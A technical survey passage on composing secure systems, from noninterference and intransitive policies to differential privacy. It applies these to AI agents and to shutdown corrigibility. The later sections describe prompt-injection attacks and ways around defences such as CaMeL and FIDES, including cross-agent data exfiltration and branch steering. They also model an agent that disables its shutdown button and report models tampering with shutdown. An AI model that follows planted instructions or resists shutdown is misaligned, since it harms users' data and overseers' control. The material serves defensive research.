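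McLean traces the failure to the order of two quantifiers. For every moment, some pair of component runs fits together up to that moment, but feedback requires the stronger condition that a single pair fits together at every moment. Connecting systems can thus break secrecy by removing runs, as refinement can.

Connecting secure components in a loop doesn't always make the system insecure. McLean describes a system that repeats its low input as low output and produces random high output. Connecting two copies of it gives a system that still satisfies generalized noninterference, because each copy's random outputs can match whatever the other needs. The "No" entries therefore mean that an engineer has to examine what the particular components do.

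Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are composed without feedback, and gave a way to connect systems with feedback that also preserves it. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) showed that feedback is the only kind of connection that can break generalized noninterference. They also gave the exact conditions under which it does, which a designer can use to build a secure system from secure parts. AI agents that reply to one another's messages form feedback loops.

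### Definitions that survive but are unsuitable

McCullough's loop satisfies noninference because the definition checks only what happens when all high events are deleted. Without high messages, there is nothing to cancel, and both, either or neither of the components may answer. The system leaks because adding a high message rules out some outcomes, which noninference doesn't check.

Noninference can also reject secure systems. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) gives the example of a system that only records low events on a high device. The low user learns nothing about high activity, but deleting the high records while keeping the low events leaves a run the system cannot produce.

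Separability doesn't let low events affect high ones, so it rejects this system too. McLean nevertheless considers separability close to ideal where this restriction is acceptable. High users could still read the low channels directly, but the system couldn't send them an audit file of low activity.

Zakinthinos and Lee define a *perfect security property* that removes the restriction by letting low events affect high outputs. They prove that this property is preserved under composition, including feedback, and that any weaker condition lets information flow from high to low users. But the property only constrains which runs are possible. They point out that even a system that satisfies separability can leak information through the probabilities of its runs.

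### Restrictiveness and its price

*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposed *restrictiveness*, a definition that holds for a whole system if it holds for each component, however the components are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a simpler example of a loop that shows what restrictiveness adds.

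Two counters, A and B, receive high messages and can send them at any time. At some point A sends B a low "stop" signal. Each counter then reports to the low user whether the total number of high messages it had sent and received by then was odd or even. Alone, each counter can hide its high inputs, because it might have sent one more high message, which would have changed its report.

When each counter sends all its high messages to the other, every such message adds one to both counts, so only messages from outside can make the counts differ. The two announcements differ exactly when the number of outside messages is odd. A Trojan horse can therefore transmit a full bit by sending either one message or none.

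The weakness is in B. Counter A controls when it sends "stop", so it can send an extra high message first, but B can't do the same because "stop" may arrive immediately after a high message. A high message followed by "stop" affects B differently from "stop" alone.

Restrictiveness rules this out by comparing the internal states of a system. Call two states *low-equivalent* if they contain the same low information. For some way of separating low information from high, the system must meet three conditions:

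- It accepts every input in every state.
- Starting from low-equivalent states, input sequences with the same low inputs can lead to low-equivalent states.
- If one of two low-equivalent states can produce a sequence of outputs, the other can produce a sequence with the same low outputs, and the resulting states are again low-equivalent.

Counter B fails. The second condition requires a high message to leave it in a low-equivalent state, so odd and even counts must be low-equivalent. But after "stop", the two states produce different announcements, which violates the third condition.

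These conditions still hold under feedback because each adjustment comes after the change that requires it. Suppose component A produces an output in one run. In the run we compare it with, A can produce outputs with the same low part, perhaps with extra high messages. Any that go to B become its inputs, and B's second condition keeps B's states in the two runs low-equivalent. B never has to change what it has already done, so one adjustment doesn't set off an endless series of others around the loop.

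Restrictiveness excludes some secure systems. A component that refuses messages when its queue is full isn't restrictive, because the sender could learn something about the component's state from a refusal. This holds even if a particular system would use the component safely. Brackin and colleagues say they don't regard restrictive systems as the only secure ones. An engineer can, however, safely include an unverified program in a restrictive system, even a Trojan horse, if the program receives only information at or below its clearance level and sends only at or above it.

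Johnson and Thayer's *forward correctability* also still holds when components are connected with feedback. It requires that if a high input changes immediately before a low input, any further changes needed to make the run possible come after the low input. Counter B fails this test too. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) shows that a weaker definition, which applies the rule to inserting a high input but not to deleting one, still holds however the components are connected.

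Mantel derives this and many earlier results from one lemma about zipping together runs of two components. The lemma's requirements depend on whether a repair in one component disturbs the other. In a product, repairs cause no disturbance, and in a cascade they cause it in only one direction. If repairs in each component can disturb the other, the components need an extra guarantee, such as forward correctability. Separability is preserved even when components are connected in a loop, because its repairs never change the high messages that pass between them, so a repair in one doesn't disturb the other.

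### Failures without a loop

Two programs can also interfere because they share memory. Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, in *Proving Concurrent Noninterference*, discuss a program that first sets a secret variable *h* to 0 and then copies *h* to a public variable *l*. Run alone, this program is secure because *l* always ends up as 0. A second program, which copies another secret *h′* into *h*, is also secure because it never changes a public variable. If the second program runs between the two steps of the first, *l* ends up equal to *h′*.

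A definition can account for this by requiring each remaining step to be secure for every value that other secure programs might have left in the secret variables. The first program does not meet such a definition, because its last step would be insecure on its own. Popescu and colleagues use machine-checked proofs to compare several such definitions. They find that definitions with stronger guarantees generally impose stricter conditions on the program.

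Many practical tools enforce *progress-insensitive noninterference*, which fails for a different reason. This definition lets a secret affect whether a program produces its next public output, but not what that output is. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* lists JSFlow, Paragon, Jif, FlowCaml, SPARK Examiner and a sequential version of LIO as tools that enforce it. The paper shows that the definition fails when programs run in parallel under a fair scheduler, which eventually gives every program its turn.

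One counterexample uses two small programs. One reads a secret number and prints 0 if the number is even and nothing if it is odd. The other always prints 1.

| Secret number | Public output of the first program | Public output of both in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0 then 1, or 1 then 0 |
| Odd | Nothing | 1 |

Progress-insensitive noninterference treats a missing output as one that may still come, so it allows a program to print 0 when a secret number is even and nothing when it is odd. If this program runs in parallel with one that prints 1, an even number can produce 0 followed by 1. With an odd number, a fair scheduler has to let the second program print 1, so the two runs differ at the first output and violate the definition. An unfair scheduler could delay the 1 forever, in which case the definition would still hold.

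In this example, composition exposes an existing leak. Anyone who sees the first program print 0 knows that the number is even, with or without the other program. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld conclude that the condition is a poor basis for reasoning about programs that run independently. The failure occurs even in a product, and one component that satisfies only this condition can break the guarantee when all the others satisfy *progress-sensitive noninterference*, a stronger definition that also forbids leaks through missing outputs. They prove that fair parallel composition preserves the stronger definition.

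### Differential privacy adds up

Differential privacy has a much simpler theory of composition. Suppose an ε₁-differentially private program publishes *z₁*, and an ε₂-differentially private program then publishes *z₂*. For adjacent databases *x* and *x′*,

P(*z₁*, *z₂* | *x*) = P(*z₁* | *x*) × P(*z₂* | *x*, *z₁*) ≤ *e*^(ε₁ + ε₂) × P(*z₁*, *z₂* | *x′*).

Each factor changes by at most its own limit, and the limits multiply. This is *basic composition*, and for *k* programs the total is ε₁ + … + ε_k. The argument does not require another run to exist. It also covers adaptive use, in which an analyst reads *z₁* before choosing the next question, as long as every question the analyst might choose has a program that satisfies the limit.

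The sum is often pessimistic. *Advanced composition*, a theorem that Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published in 2010, gives a smaller total for large *k*. If each of *k* programs is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then for any δ′ > 0 the combination is (ε′, *k*δ + δ′)-differentially private, where

ε′ = ε √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(*e*^ε − 1).

For a given pair of adjacent databases, some answers are evidence for one and some for the other, so they partly cancel. The square root reflects this cancellation, and δ′ covers the rare cases where most answers point the same way. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the totals are:

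| Number of answers | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |

The basic bound is better for ten answers. For a thousand, both bounds are too large to offer much protection, so composition keeps the same kind of guarantee but weakens it.

An analyst may also question several interactive systems at once, using an answer from one to choose a question for another. In *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan and Wang (2021) proved that for systems with δ = 0, the combined privacy guarantee is no worse than for non-interactive programs with the same limits. Their bound for positive δ was weaker, but Lyu (2022) proved the optimal one in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy*. Switching between systems therefore gives an adversary no advantage in either case.

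These theorems assume that the systems don't communicate or interact with one another, a condition that *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) includes in its definition of concurrent composition. The analyst may carry published answers between systems, because the proof already accounts for everything the analyst sees. The theorems don't cover a private connection through which one system could send another its data or random numbers.

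The random noise must also be independent. Suppose one program publishes the number of infected patients plus noise, and another publishes the number excluding Ann plus noise. If both start their random number generators from the same seed, they may add identical noise. Subtracting one answer from the other then reveals whether Ann is infected, so the two programs together satisfy no limit, even though each satisfies its own.

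Probabilistic noninterference depends on the same condition. If one program publishes a secret bit XORed with a random bit, and another publishes the random bit, each program on its own has zero capacity, but anyone who sees both outputs can calculate the secret. The two programs exchange no messages, but they share the random bit.

### What adds up for leakage

Adding up the components' min-entropy leakage works for capacities but not always for leakage under a particular prior. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) studies channels that run in parallel, either on separate secrets or on the same one. It assumes the channels are independent, meaning that once the secrets are fixed, one channel's output doesn't influence the other's.

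If two channels *C₁* and *C₂* share a secret, the probability of a pair of outputs is then *C₁*(*x*, *y₁*) × *C₂*(*x*, *y₂*). The maximum of this product over *x* can't exceed the product of the two separate maxima. Adding up over all pairs of outputs and taking logarithms gives

capacity of both together ≤ capacity of *C₁* + capacity of *C₂*.

If the components have separate secrets, their combined capacity equals the sum of their individual capacities, because each maximum can be taken over its own secret. If they share a secret, the combined capacity can be smaller. For example, testing two different guesses against the same password leaks up to one bit per test, but the pair of tests has only three possible results because both guesses can't be right, so its capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

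Leakage under a fixed prior is less predictable. When the program reports a secret bit correctly three times in four, one report leaks nothing to an observer who starts out 90% sure that the bit is 0, because the best guess is still 0 whatever the report. But if three independent reports are all 1, the best guess becomes 1. Three reports therefore raise the overall chance of a correct guess from 0.9 to about 0.928, a leak of about 0.04 bits. Adding up measured leakages can thus underestimate the total, while adding the capacities of independent channels does not.

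A cascade of two channels can't have a higher capacity than the first channel if the second channel's only input is the first one's output. Someone who sees the first channel's output can simulate the second channel and then use any strategy for guessing the secret from the final output.

Kawamoto and colleagues use the leakage of each component to derive upper and lower bounds on the leakage of a large system, for several gain functions. This avoids calculating the whole system's channel, which grows exponentially with the number of components. They test the bounds on Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it through other users. When a route breaks in a mobile network, the sender has to repeat the protocol, and each repetition leaks more about their identity.

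These bounds do not cover McCullough's loop, because its components influence each other's outputs. Adding the capacities of the two fast components would give zero, but the actual capacity is 0.32 bits.

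## Influence allowed only through an intermediary

Many organisations release secret material only after a censor has reviewed it. Plain noninterference forbids such releases. Suppose High writes a report, Censor approves it and Public reads it. Deleting High's commands would change what Public sees, because Censor would have no report to approve. A policy that lets High influence Public would permit the release, but it would also let High send reports to Public without review.

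Rushby gives the example of an encryption controller with a Red side, which receives messages in plain text, and a Black side, which sends them out over a network. Message bodies pass through an encryption device called Crypto. Headers have to stay readable for the network to deliver the messages, so they pass through a separate component called Bypass. Nothing may get from Red to Black by any other route. Rushby calls such a requirement *channel control*.

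An *intransitive policy* states the requirement by listing who may influence whom directly. High may influence Censor and Censor may influence Public, but High may not influence Public directly. Goguen and Meseguer's definition can't give this policy its intended meaning. Rushby argues that, under their definition, the policy makes sense only if Censor consists of two isolated halves, one that receives High's reports and one that writes to Public. Censor could then never publish anything it had read.

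Some policies forbid indirect influence. A social network user may want friends to see her photos but not friends of friends, even if a friend is willing to pass them on. In *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled*, Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld call such policies nontransitive and show how to enforce them with ordinary noninterference tools. An intransitive policy, by contrast, allows indirect influence but controls which intermediaries it passes through.

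### Keeping actions that have a permitted path

In the 1980s, Haigh and Young changed the rule for which actions the purge deletes. An action by High may matter to Public if Censor acts afterwards, since Censor could have passed its effects on. Rushby made the rule precise. To purge a sequence of actions *w* for an observer *u*:

1. Start with a set of *sources* that contains only *u*.
2. Go through *w* from the last action to the first. If the party who took the action may directly influence anyone in the set, keep the action and add that party to the set. Otherwise delete the action.

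Call the remaining sequence ipurge(*w*, *u*), for "intransitive purge". A system is secure if, for every *w* and *u*,

view(*w*, *u*) = view(ipurge(*w*, *u*), *u*).

Suppose High writes a first draft, Censor reviews the file, High writes a second draft, and Public reads the published version. The purge for Public runs as follows:

| Action, from last to first | Sources so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
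| Public reads | Public | Keep |
| High writes draft 2 | Public | Delete |
| Censor reviews the file | Public | Keep, add Censor |
| High writes draft 1 | Public, Censor | Keep, add High |

Public may therefore see effects of the first draft, but the second draft must not affect what Public sees until Censor acts again. The ordinary purge would delete both drafts, so Public would have to see the same output as if Censor had reviewed an empty file. Rushby proves that the two purges always give the same result for transitive policies, such as those based on clearance levels.

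Rushby also gives a condition that engineers can check without considering sequences of actions. A system that enforces its access rules satisfies the policy if the policy lets A influence B directly whenever A can write to a memory location that B can read. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) reports that several large projects have proved that intransitive policies hold for separation kernels, which are small operating systems that keep programs apart on shared hardware.

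### Two downgraders and a leaked order

Van der Meyden (2015) argues that this definition still permits some flows it was meant to exclude. His counterexample has two secret parties, H1 and H2. Each has its own downgrader, D1 or D2, which may pass information on to a public observer L. H1 may influence only D1, and H2 may influence only D2. Compare two sequences, where each action has the name of the party who takes it:

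- H1, H2, D1, D2
- H2, H1, D1, D2

In the counterexample, L sees a 1 after the first sequence and a 2 after the second, so L learns which secret party acted first. The intransitive purge deletes nothing from either sequence, because each secret action has a permitted path to L through a later downgrader. The definition therefore compares each sequence only with itself, so this leak does not violate it.

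Neither downgrader could have told L the order in which H1 and H2 acted. D1 is allowed to know about H1's actions but not H2's, and D2 about H2's but not H1's. Even if they pooled what they are allowed to know, they couldn't work out the order, because the model gives them no shared clock. The information must have reached L by a route that bypasses them both.

Van der Meyden's stronger definition, *TA-security*, keeps a record of the most that each party is permitted to know. Write ta_*u*(*w*) for *u*'s record after the sequence *w*. Every record starts out empty. When party *v* takes an action *a*, the records change by the rule

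ta_*u*(*wa*) = (ta_*u*(*w*), ta_*v*(*w*), *a*) if *v* may influence *u*, and ta_*u*(*wa*) = ta_*u*(*w*) otherwise.

When an agent acts, everyone it may influence thus receives a record of the action and everything the agent was permitted to know just before it. A system is TA-secure if observer *u* sees the same thing after *w* as after *w′* whenever ta_*u*(*w*) = ta_*u*(*w′*).

In both sequences, when D1 acts its record contains only H1's action, and when D2 acts its record contains only H2's action. L receives these records in the same order both times, so its final record is the same. TA-security therefore requires L to see the same thing in both sequences, and the counterexample fails this requirement.

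In *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues prove that TA-security is exactly Rushby's definition plus a rule about order. An observer may learn the order of two neighbouring actions only if the parties that took them may both directly influence the same party, and that party either is the observer or acts in the sequence from those two actions onward. Van der Meyden also proves that Rushby's step-by-step verification method works for every TA-secure system and no others. Rushby had shown only that a system that passes meets his own, weaker definition.

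### A censor who never opened the file

TA-security lets a mediator pass on anything it is permitted to know, even if it has not observed it. Eggert and colleagues describe a system in which a downgrader always sees the same blank screen, but when it presses its button, Low learns whether High has acted. The system is TA-secure because the policy permits the downgrader to know about High's actions. *TO-security*, also due to van der Meyden, lets a mediator pass on only what it has observed, so this system is not TO-secure.

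Eggert and colleagues worked out how hard it is to check each definition for a system with *s* states, *a* possible actions and *d* parties:

| Definition | What may affect the observer | Time needed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain noninterference | Actions by parties who may influence the observer directly | Proportional to *s*²*ad* |
| Rushby's definition | Actions with a permitted path to the observer | Proportional to *s*³*a*²*d* |
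| TA-security | What the mediators were permitted to know | Proportional to *s*³*a*³*d* |
| TO-security | What the mediators had observed | No algorithm works for all systems |

All three times are polynomial upper bounds. No algorithm can decide TO-security for every system, even under one fixed policy with four parties. The proof reduces the Post correspondence problem, an undecidable word puzzle, to checking whether a small system is TO-secure. An engineer can still prove TO-security for a particular system, but anyone who wants to guarantee that reviewers see what they approve can't rely on an automatic checker to settle every case.

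These results are for deterministic systems. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang (2012), in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, show that in nondeterministic systems one also has to consider observers who collude. For example, if one observer sees a random bit and another sees a secret bit XORed with it, they can recover the secret together but not alone. Engelhardt and colleagues also find that it matters whether colluders share information during the run or only afterwards, because sharing during the run can reveal the order of events.

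### Developer, operator, user and document

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how the two companies want their models to behave, both rank the sources of instructions. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then instructions from users. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, the model should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, though the order isn't strict. The model should treat instructions inside a document or search result as information, not as commands.

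One can write the part about documents as an intransitive policy:

| Party | May directly influence |
|---|---|
| Developer, operator and user | The agent's plan |
| The plan | The agent's actions |
| Retrieved documents | A check |
| The check | The agent's actions |

The check could be a program that accepts only a valid date, or a person who approves a payment. Suppose an agent reads an email and the check extracts a meeting date from it. The agent then reads a web page and creates a calendar entry. The intransitive purge keeps the email and deletes the web page, so the calendar entry has to be the same as if the agent had never opened the page.

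The policy lets both operators and users influence the plan, but it doesn't rank them, so it doesn't determine who prevails when they disagree. Ranking them takes a conditional requirement. If the operator has forbidden refunds, for example, a user's request for one should not affect whether the agent pays it.

Permissions can also change partway through a task, as when an operator decides to trust users with more settings. Eggert and van der Meyden extend TA-security to such policies and find two versions of it, one that gives priority to what the policy permits and one that gives priority to what it prohibits. The two versions agree only under a condition on what each party knows about the current policy.

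Training a model to follow a hierarchy can make it less likely to obey a planted instruction, but it doesn't enforce the policy in the table, because the model still reads the document alongside the user's request. To rule out direct influence, designers have to keep the document away from whatever chooses the actions.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced such a design, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text and returns values, but can't use tools.

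*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a three-step program that reads the messages in a channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An instruction planted in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone read the messages. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these tags before each tool call. A policy can then block messages to an address taken from an untrusted source.

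FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model choose each step after seeing earlier results. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so FIDES does not have to mark the whole context as untrusted. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a fixed format.

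Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and schedule a meeting if one of them requests it. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request, so it queries the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer. FIDES labels the answer as untrusted but limited to one bit, and a policy may allow such a value where it would block free text. The planner then has the quarantined model extract the meeting details and passes them to the calendar without reading them. This combines an intermediary with a limit on capacity, since each yes-or-no answer lets the emails influence the plan by at most one bit.

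FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, but not the stronger property of noninterference. Explicit secrecy rules out copying secret data to a public place, but not leaks through the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues, who prove the guarantee, consider noninterference too restrictive because it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something secret.

Both systems have been through AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and a set of planted attacks. Using GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

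| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, but with checks none succeeded against either. Some of the lost utility is deliberate, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Some also comes from the model's mistakes in handling variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

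Results for CaMeL vary even more with the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces figures in which CaMeL with o4-mini completed 62.5% to 81.4% of tasks, depending on the setting, and one of 963 attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three settings but only 1.4% in travel. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

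Much of the drop in task completion comes from tracking and checking data rather than from fixing the plan in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of banking tasks CaMeL completes. In tests of *SPA*, which also plans before it reads data, adding flow control cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% and reduced successful attacks only from 0.4% to zero. Fixing the plan had already stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, though attacks that target the data instead of the plan might succeed more often.

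CaMeL also uses more computation. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as without a defence. Writing the whole plan in advance is even harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover anything that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls on AgentDojo.

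### Ways around the mediator

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants' details. The coordinating agent never obeyed the planted instruction, but it pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

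The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate defences had crossed from one agent to another as part of a request.

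On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models in the test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 points and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to plan better around data they can't see.

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a leak through the software around CaMeL. When CaMeL's policy blocks a program, an ordinary loop outside the tracked system lets the model try again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. A program that adapts each attempt to the previous result can extract the entire secret. To avoid such gaps, the paper's machine-checked guarantee covers the program that calls the model. An agent built this way completed about as many banking tasks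 as CaMeL without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the privileged model's program for missing mediators before the program runs. It translates the program into a finite-state model and checks that against rules in temporal logic. One rule for a security team prohibits the agent from disconnecting a computer from the network until someone approves. If a path through the program skips the approval, the checker returns that path so that the privileged model can repair the program. The translation overestimates what loops can do, so the checker may reject safe programs.

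### Who decides what the mediator releases

An intransitive policy specifies which component must mediate, but not whether it mediates well. Rushby notes in a footnote that specifying what Crypto and Bypass must do is a separate problem. A Bypass that copied entire messages into their headers would satisfy the policy, and so would a censor who approved everything. Engelhardt and colleagues see the benefit as narrowing what needs proof. Once the architecture guarantees that secrets can leave only through the encryption components, engineers can concentrate on showing that those components encrypt everything they send. Similarly, a policy might permit an AI system to influence its principals' decision to shut it down only by reporting honestly to them, but the policy alone wouldn't make the reports honest.

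In CaMeL and FIDES, the quarantined model is a mediator that attackers can manipulate. Costa and colleagues point out that an attacker's email could make the model produce an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person, as planned. They don't count cases like this, where the attacker changes some text but not the agent's actions, as successful attacks. An attacker can also exploit choices in the plan itself. If the user says "send Bob the report if his email says he has signed the contract", anyone who can forge the email decides whether the report goes out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and multi-CaMeL doesn't prevent it.

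*Robust declassification*, which Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001, addresses this weakness directly. Gradual release, discussed earlier, restricts when a program may reveal a secret. Robust declassification requires that an attacker have no influence over what it reveals. Let view(*s*, *a*) be what the attacker sees when the secret is *s* and the attacker supplies the untrusted input *a*. In a simple form, the definition requires for all secrets *s*, *s′* and all inputs *a*, *a′* that

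view(*s*, *a*) = view(*s′*, *a*) implies view(*s*, *a′*) = view(*s′*, *a′*).

The definition requires that if one input doesn't let the attacker tell two secrets apart, no other input does either. Consider a payroll program that publishes whichever salary record an outsider requests. Two payrolls that differ only in record 2 look the same to someone who requests record 1, but not to someone who requests record 2, so the program violates the definition. If the program is deterministic, four runs are enough to show the violation, one for each combination of payroll and request. A program that always publishes record 1 satisfies the definition, even if publishing that record is unwise, because the attacker doesn't choose it.

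The report for Bob fails the same test. Someone who forges an email can get the report released by writing "signed" instead of "not signed". FIDES's one-bit answers create this problem whenever the planner uses one to decide whether to send something confidential. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy, which allows consequential tool calls only in a trusted context, is a form of robust declassification. Any release then results from a trusted decision, so one can assume it was intentional.

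Taken literally, the definition forbids login screens, because the user's guess affects what the program reveals. If the password is either A or B, guessing A reveals which one it is, but guessing C does not. The program therefore has to endorse the guess, meaning treat it as trusted, before revealing whether it is right. Endorsement needs its own safeguard, or attackers could get anything they submit endorsed.

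In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017), Cecchetti, Myers and Arden proposed *transparent endorsement*, a rule under which a program may endorse someone's input only if that person could have read it. Suppose Alice submits a sealed bid at an auction. Bob can't open it, but he finds a way to submit "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer accepts this, Bob outbids Alice without learning her number. Under transparent endorsement the auctioneer has to reject it, because Bob couldn't have read the amount he was submitting. *Nonmalleable information flow* combines this rule with robust declassification. The name comes from cryptography, where malleable encryption lets someone change an encrypted message in a predictable way without decrypting it.

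A supplier who doesn't know a company's maximum budget could try Bob's trick on its purchasing agent by writing in an offer that the price equals that budget. An agent that filled in the number and then accepted it as the supplier's own price would spend the whole budget. Transparent endorsement would make the agent refuse the offer until the supplier named a figure.

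## Respect for shutdown as a comparison of executions

People who run an AI system need to be able to stop it, and this can go wrong in three ways. The system may keep running after someone presses the off switch. It may stop reliably but talk its principals out of pressing. Or it may leave both the switch and the principals alone but secretly rush through its riskiest work because it expects a press soon. Each failure breaks a different requirement:

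| Requirement | Statement | What a check has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | After a press, the system stops | Each execution by itself |
| Non-influence | The system's aims make no difference to whether the principals press | Executions with different aims |
| Unchanged conduct | The prospect of a press makes no difference to what the system does beforehand | Executions with different expectations |

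Obedience is a trace property. If the deadline is ten steps, a single execution in which the switch is pressed and the system doesn't stop within ten steps shows that the system violates it. Obedience is weak on its own. A system that makes sure nobody can reach the switch satisfies it, because the switch is never pressed. The other two requirements compare executions, so the record of a single run can't show whether they hold.

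### Varying what the agent expects

Suppose a test for unchanged conduct compares two executions with the same inputs until noon, when someone presses the button in only one of them. Every system passes if the test compares only conduct before noon. What an agent does in the morning can depend only on the inputs it has received by then, so its conduct is the same in both executions, or equally probable if it acts at random. This is true even of an agent that spends the morning cutting the button's wires.

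A later press can affect earlier conduct only through the agent's expectation of it, so the comparison has to vary that expectation and hold the task fixed. Let *a*(*i*, *q*) be what the agent does before any press when its task is *i* and it expects a press with probability *q*. Unchanged conduct requires

*a*(*i*, *q*) = *a*(*i*, *q′*) for all *i*, *q* and *q′*.

This is the two-run form of noninterference, with the agent's forecast as the high input and its conduct as the low output.

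Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, being stopped early is worth 0, and the agent expects its shutdown button to be pressed with probability 0.3. It can disable the button, which reduces the value by 1. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that maximises expected value therefore disables it. It does so because a stop would leave the task unfinished, and the calculation includes no fear of shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that experiments have found some current models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

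For other forecasts, leaving the button alone is worth 10 − 10*q*, so the agent disables it whenever *q* is above 0.1. Comparing forecasts of 0.05 and 0.3 reveals the violation, because the agent disables the button only at 0.3. Comparing 0.2 and 0.3 doesn't, because the agent disables the button in both cases.

An obvious remedy is to make an early stop worth more. Suppose the agent can also press the button itself at a cost of 1:

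| Value of an early stop | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | **9** | −1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | **11** |

At 10, the agent has no reason to tamper in either direction, but it also won't give up any value to keep the button working. If the button is about to fail and repairing it would lower the agent's value by 0.01, the agent gets 9.99 by repairing it and 10 by letting it fail.

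*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves the general pattern. If the value of a stop is too low, the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press. If it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to cause one, perhaps by doing harm so that its programmers press the button. How precise the value has to be depends on how much utility the agent loses by tampering. In the example, any value between about 6.7 and 11.4 keeps the agent from tampering with the button. If tampering loses the agent only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.7 and 10.1. A more capable agent loses less by tampering, so it needs a more exact value.

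### Why the button can't be isolated from the agent

Strict noninterference between agent and button would treat the agent's actions as the high input and the principals' decision to press as the low output. Suppose an agent finds a fault in its own code. If it reports the fault, the principals press the button, and if it stays silent, they don't. The decision depends on the agent's action, so reporting the fault violates the definition. An inert agent satisfies the definition because it never does anything that people could react to.

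Varying the agent's aims instead of its actions, as in the table of requirements, does not fix this. An agent that reports faults only if it has good aims would still fail, while one that cuts the wires whatever its aims would pass, because its aims make no difference. An intransitive policy that allows only honest reports doesn't help either, since it can't make the reports honest.

Soares and colleagues restrict the agent's incentives instead. They list five desiderata for corrigibility, or openness to correction, in the shutdown case:

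1. The agent has an incentive to shut down once someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, it pursues its normal goal.

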